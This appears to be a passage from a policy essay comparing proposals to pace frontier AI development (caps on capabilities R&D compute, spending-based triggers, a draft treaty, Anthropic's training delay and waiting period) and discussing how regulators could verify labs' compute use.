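Under a single limit on all development compute, a lab would not escape the limit by moving chips between experiments, internal inference and final training runs. It could evade the limit only by disguising development as customer inference or by using chips the regulator can't see.

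Dean and Larsen, who work with the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project, make a similar proposal. They would cap the share of compute that goes to "capabilities R&D", which includes safety work that also makes models more capable. In their invented example, a company reduces this share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term means a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI doing AI research.

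A 15% cap would allow the example lab $1.05 billion for capabilities work, a 79% cut if all its development counted as capabilities work. The lab would then need $3.95 billion of other work, such as customer inference or safety research, to keep all its chips busy. If it couldn't find any and gave up the idle chips, its total compute would fall, which would lower the cap too. With customer inference unchanged at $2 billion, the lab could spend only about $350 million on capabilities work.

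A percentage cap therefore rewards labs for having many customers. Each extra dollar spent on customer inference permits about 18 cents of research, so a lab might give away long answers or unlimited free use just to raise its allowance. Customers might welcome this, but an inspector would have to decide whether the use was genuine.

The allowance would also grow with the lab, returning to $5 billion after about 17 months if total compute tripled each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the length of tasks AI can complete as growing at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. In that model, a one-time cut in the research share would delay progress but not permanently change its growth rate. A lasting slowdown would require a percentage that falls over time or a cap set at a fixed amount of compute.

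Lifland and colleagues also propose a version based on minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside users and 25% for safety research. The example lab would have $350 million left for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, auditors would check only that the lab had published the code and results, with limited exceptions. Publication would discourage the lab from using the safety allocation for valuable capabilities work, because competitors could copy the results. The group's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a regulator could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference.

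### Rules that cover the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on a company's research spending instead of a model's training compute. Their sample law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It would cover the example lab based on compute spending alone, however the lab divides its $5 billion. It probably wouldn't cover MiniMax or Z.ai, since each spent far less than $1 billion on development compute.

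Lawmakers would still have to choose which duties apply to companies above the spending trigger, which does not itself cap compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples range from disclosing risky internal uses of AI to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants. Such rules could cover how a company guards its algorithms or monitors its research agents, even if none of its models crosses a compute threshold. Lawmakers could also apply a compute cap only to companies above the trigger, so that start-ups would not have to account for every chip.

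One objection is that a company could spread its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and bankruptcy, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They don't fully answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers, but they argue that the largest companies would still need separate oversight because their systems would pose new kinds of risk.

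### A draft treaty with very low limits

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would allow clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to operate only in monitored facilities.

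| Rule for training runs | Limit | Approximate cost at the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring above | 10²² FLOP | $16,000 | 3 weeks |
| No post-training above | 10²³ FLOP | $160,000 | 7 months |
| No training run above | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 5.7 years |

The costs and times assume 35% utilization. "Post-training" includes any further training of models that predate the treaty, so a lab couldn't spend heavily to keep improving an existing frontier model. The definition of a training run also includes large hyperparameter searches, which may prevent a lab from counting each small run in a search separately.

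Under these limits, the example lab could still buy about 2,800 runs a year at 10²⁴ FLOP with its $4.5 billion. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification of the treaty. Runs large enough to require approval could use only methods on an approved list.

They justify the research ban with an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two and a half years the cluster limit would have to be about one H100, down from 16, to give the same protection. A breakthrough could make the limit obsolete much sooner. Barnett, one of the treaty's four authors, had found that a limit of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations he catalogued.

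Customers could keep using existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would miss out on useful new capabilities, that industry would bear large costs and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction, a premise that matters much more to the case for the treaty than to the case for a modest cap. They also see no political will for such an agreement at present.

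### Anthropic's delay and the two-week wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but supports slowing down. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning more reliable good behaviour, according to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No security incident prompted the decision.

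The restriction resembles a temporary limit on final runs. If the example lab delayed a run like GPT-4.5's by six weeks, it would free about $134 million of compute, or 2.7% of its yearly development budget, for other work. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the resulting median delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

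The model represents a lab's capability as its accumulated training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Experiments and research labour, both human and AI, improve the software. During the delay the lab accumulates less training compute, but its software keeps improving. The lost compute then matters less and less as later runs add much larger amounts.

A simplified calculation shows how losing six weeks of training can delay a lab by only a few days. Suppose the lab's accumulated training compute triples each year, its software becomes ten times as efficient each year, and dangerous capabilities are a year away. If the lab has 1 unit of training compute now, it would normally have 3 in a year. Losing six weeks of training costs it about 0.13 units, or 4.5% of the 3 units. But compute multiplied by efficiency is growing thirtyfold a year, so the lab makes up the loss in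 about five days. If software efficiency were improving a hundredfold a year by then, it would take about three days.

The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that software progress continues at nearly full speed. A six-week halt to all development would cause a much longer delay. The multiplication probably makes the estimate too low, because it applies each new algorithm to all earlier training compute, when a real lab would have to train again with the new algorithm.

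Anthropic's other commitment restricts internal inference. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei suggests the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait doesn't reduce research compute, because staff can still use the previous model.

| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay |
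|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

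The estimates for the 60-day wait generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute the modest effect to the small gap between a new AI model and the one it replaces. The total delay can exceed the wait, probably because a 60-day-old AI model falls further behind when progress is faster.

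These figures depend on one group's forecasts. All the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) expected fully automated AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Gould and Bostock's result comes from the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation. The ranking of the measures is more credible than the number of days, because the ranking follows from how much research each measure leaves untouched.

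Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose customers in six weeks, so the delay can be substantial for the company even if it hardly affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. If superintelligence were six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks.

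elifland and romeo compare waiting periods with research caps and judge caps to be similarly good or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more long-term benefits. Amodei prefers to block the training or use of models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety and security.

### Can an inspector tell the uses apart?

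No outside measurement can reliably separate all four uses of compute. Training and inference are the easiest to distinguish, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. But reinforcement learning mixes the two, and electricity use is a poor guide, as Olmo 3's rollouts showed.

Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections. However, the technology for checking chips remotely is still at an early stage, and owners could decline to install the necessary updates.

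Experiments and final runs are much harder to separate, because they use chips in the same way. An inspector would need the lab's code, records and explanations to tell them apart. Scher and colleagues propose checking a ban on research by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers how governments could verify such bans, but leaves open which research the bans should cover.

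Internal and customer inference can run on the same model and the same chips, so inspectors would need to know who made each request. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would record each inference job's account, model and number of tokens, and would link research jobs to the agents that started them. The logs would omit the text of conversations that the lab has promised not to keep, so inspectors would see that a customer used the compute but not what for.

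Lifland divides the inspector's task into checking that known chips do what the lab reports and checking that the lab has no hidden chips. Even a waiting period requires both checks, because the lab could run a restricted model on hidden chips or report its own research as customer use. Dean and Larsen estimate that a thorough auditing system, which no lab has yet built, could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a lab under a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

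Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that frontier AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because it is difficult to verify. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about verification because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Their argument is stronger for large training runs than for research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

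### Objections to capping research

Detailed accounts of every computing job would be a burden on labs and on regulators that have few technical experts. Applying the requirement only above a spending threshold would limit this burden to a handful of companies. Lifland and colleagues also think the United States could impose a basic restriction with little preparation, but that preparing first would make it cheaper and more effective.

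A compute cap in only one country could help that country's competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This weakens the objection only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

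Labs also have strong reasons to keep their records secret, since records that would reveal a hidden experiment could also reveal a valuable discovery. Dean and Larsen propose publishing only overall shares, the auditing method and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab had classified as non-capabilities work. The auditor would still see far more, so protecting the lab's secrets would depend on the auditor's security.

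Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. One reason is that the boundary between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest solution is to classify everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they reject this because it would give labs no reason to move compute to safety research or public access. Their narrower definition ignores activities that use very little compute.

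That exception is a problem because small experiments can produce important ideas, as Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests. He concludes that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that governments would probably need to combine caps with other measures. But if the compute that innovations use keeps growing at its past rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP or about 1,000 H100s could slow research by 2028. Such a cap would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.
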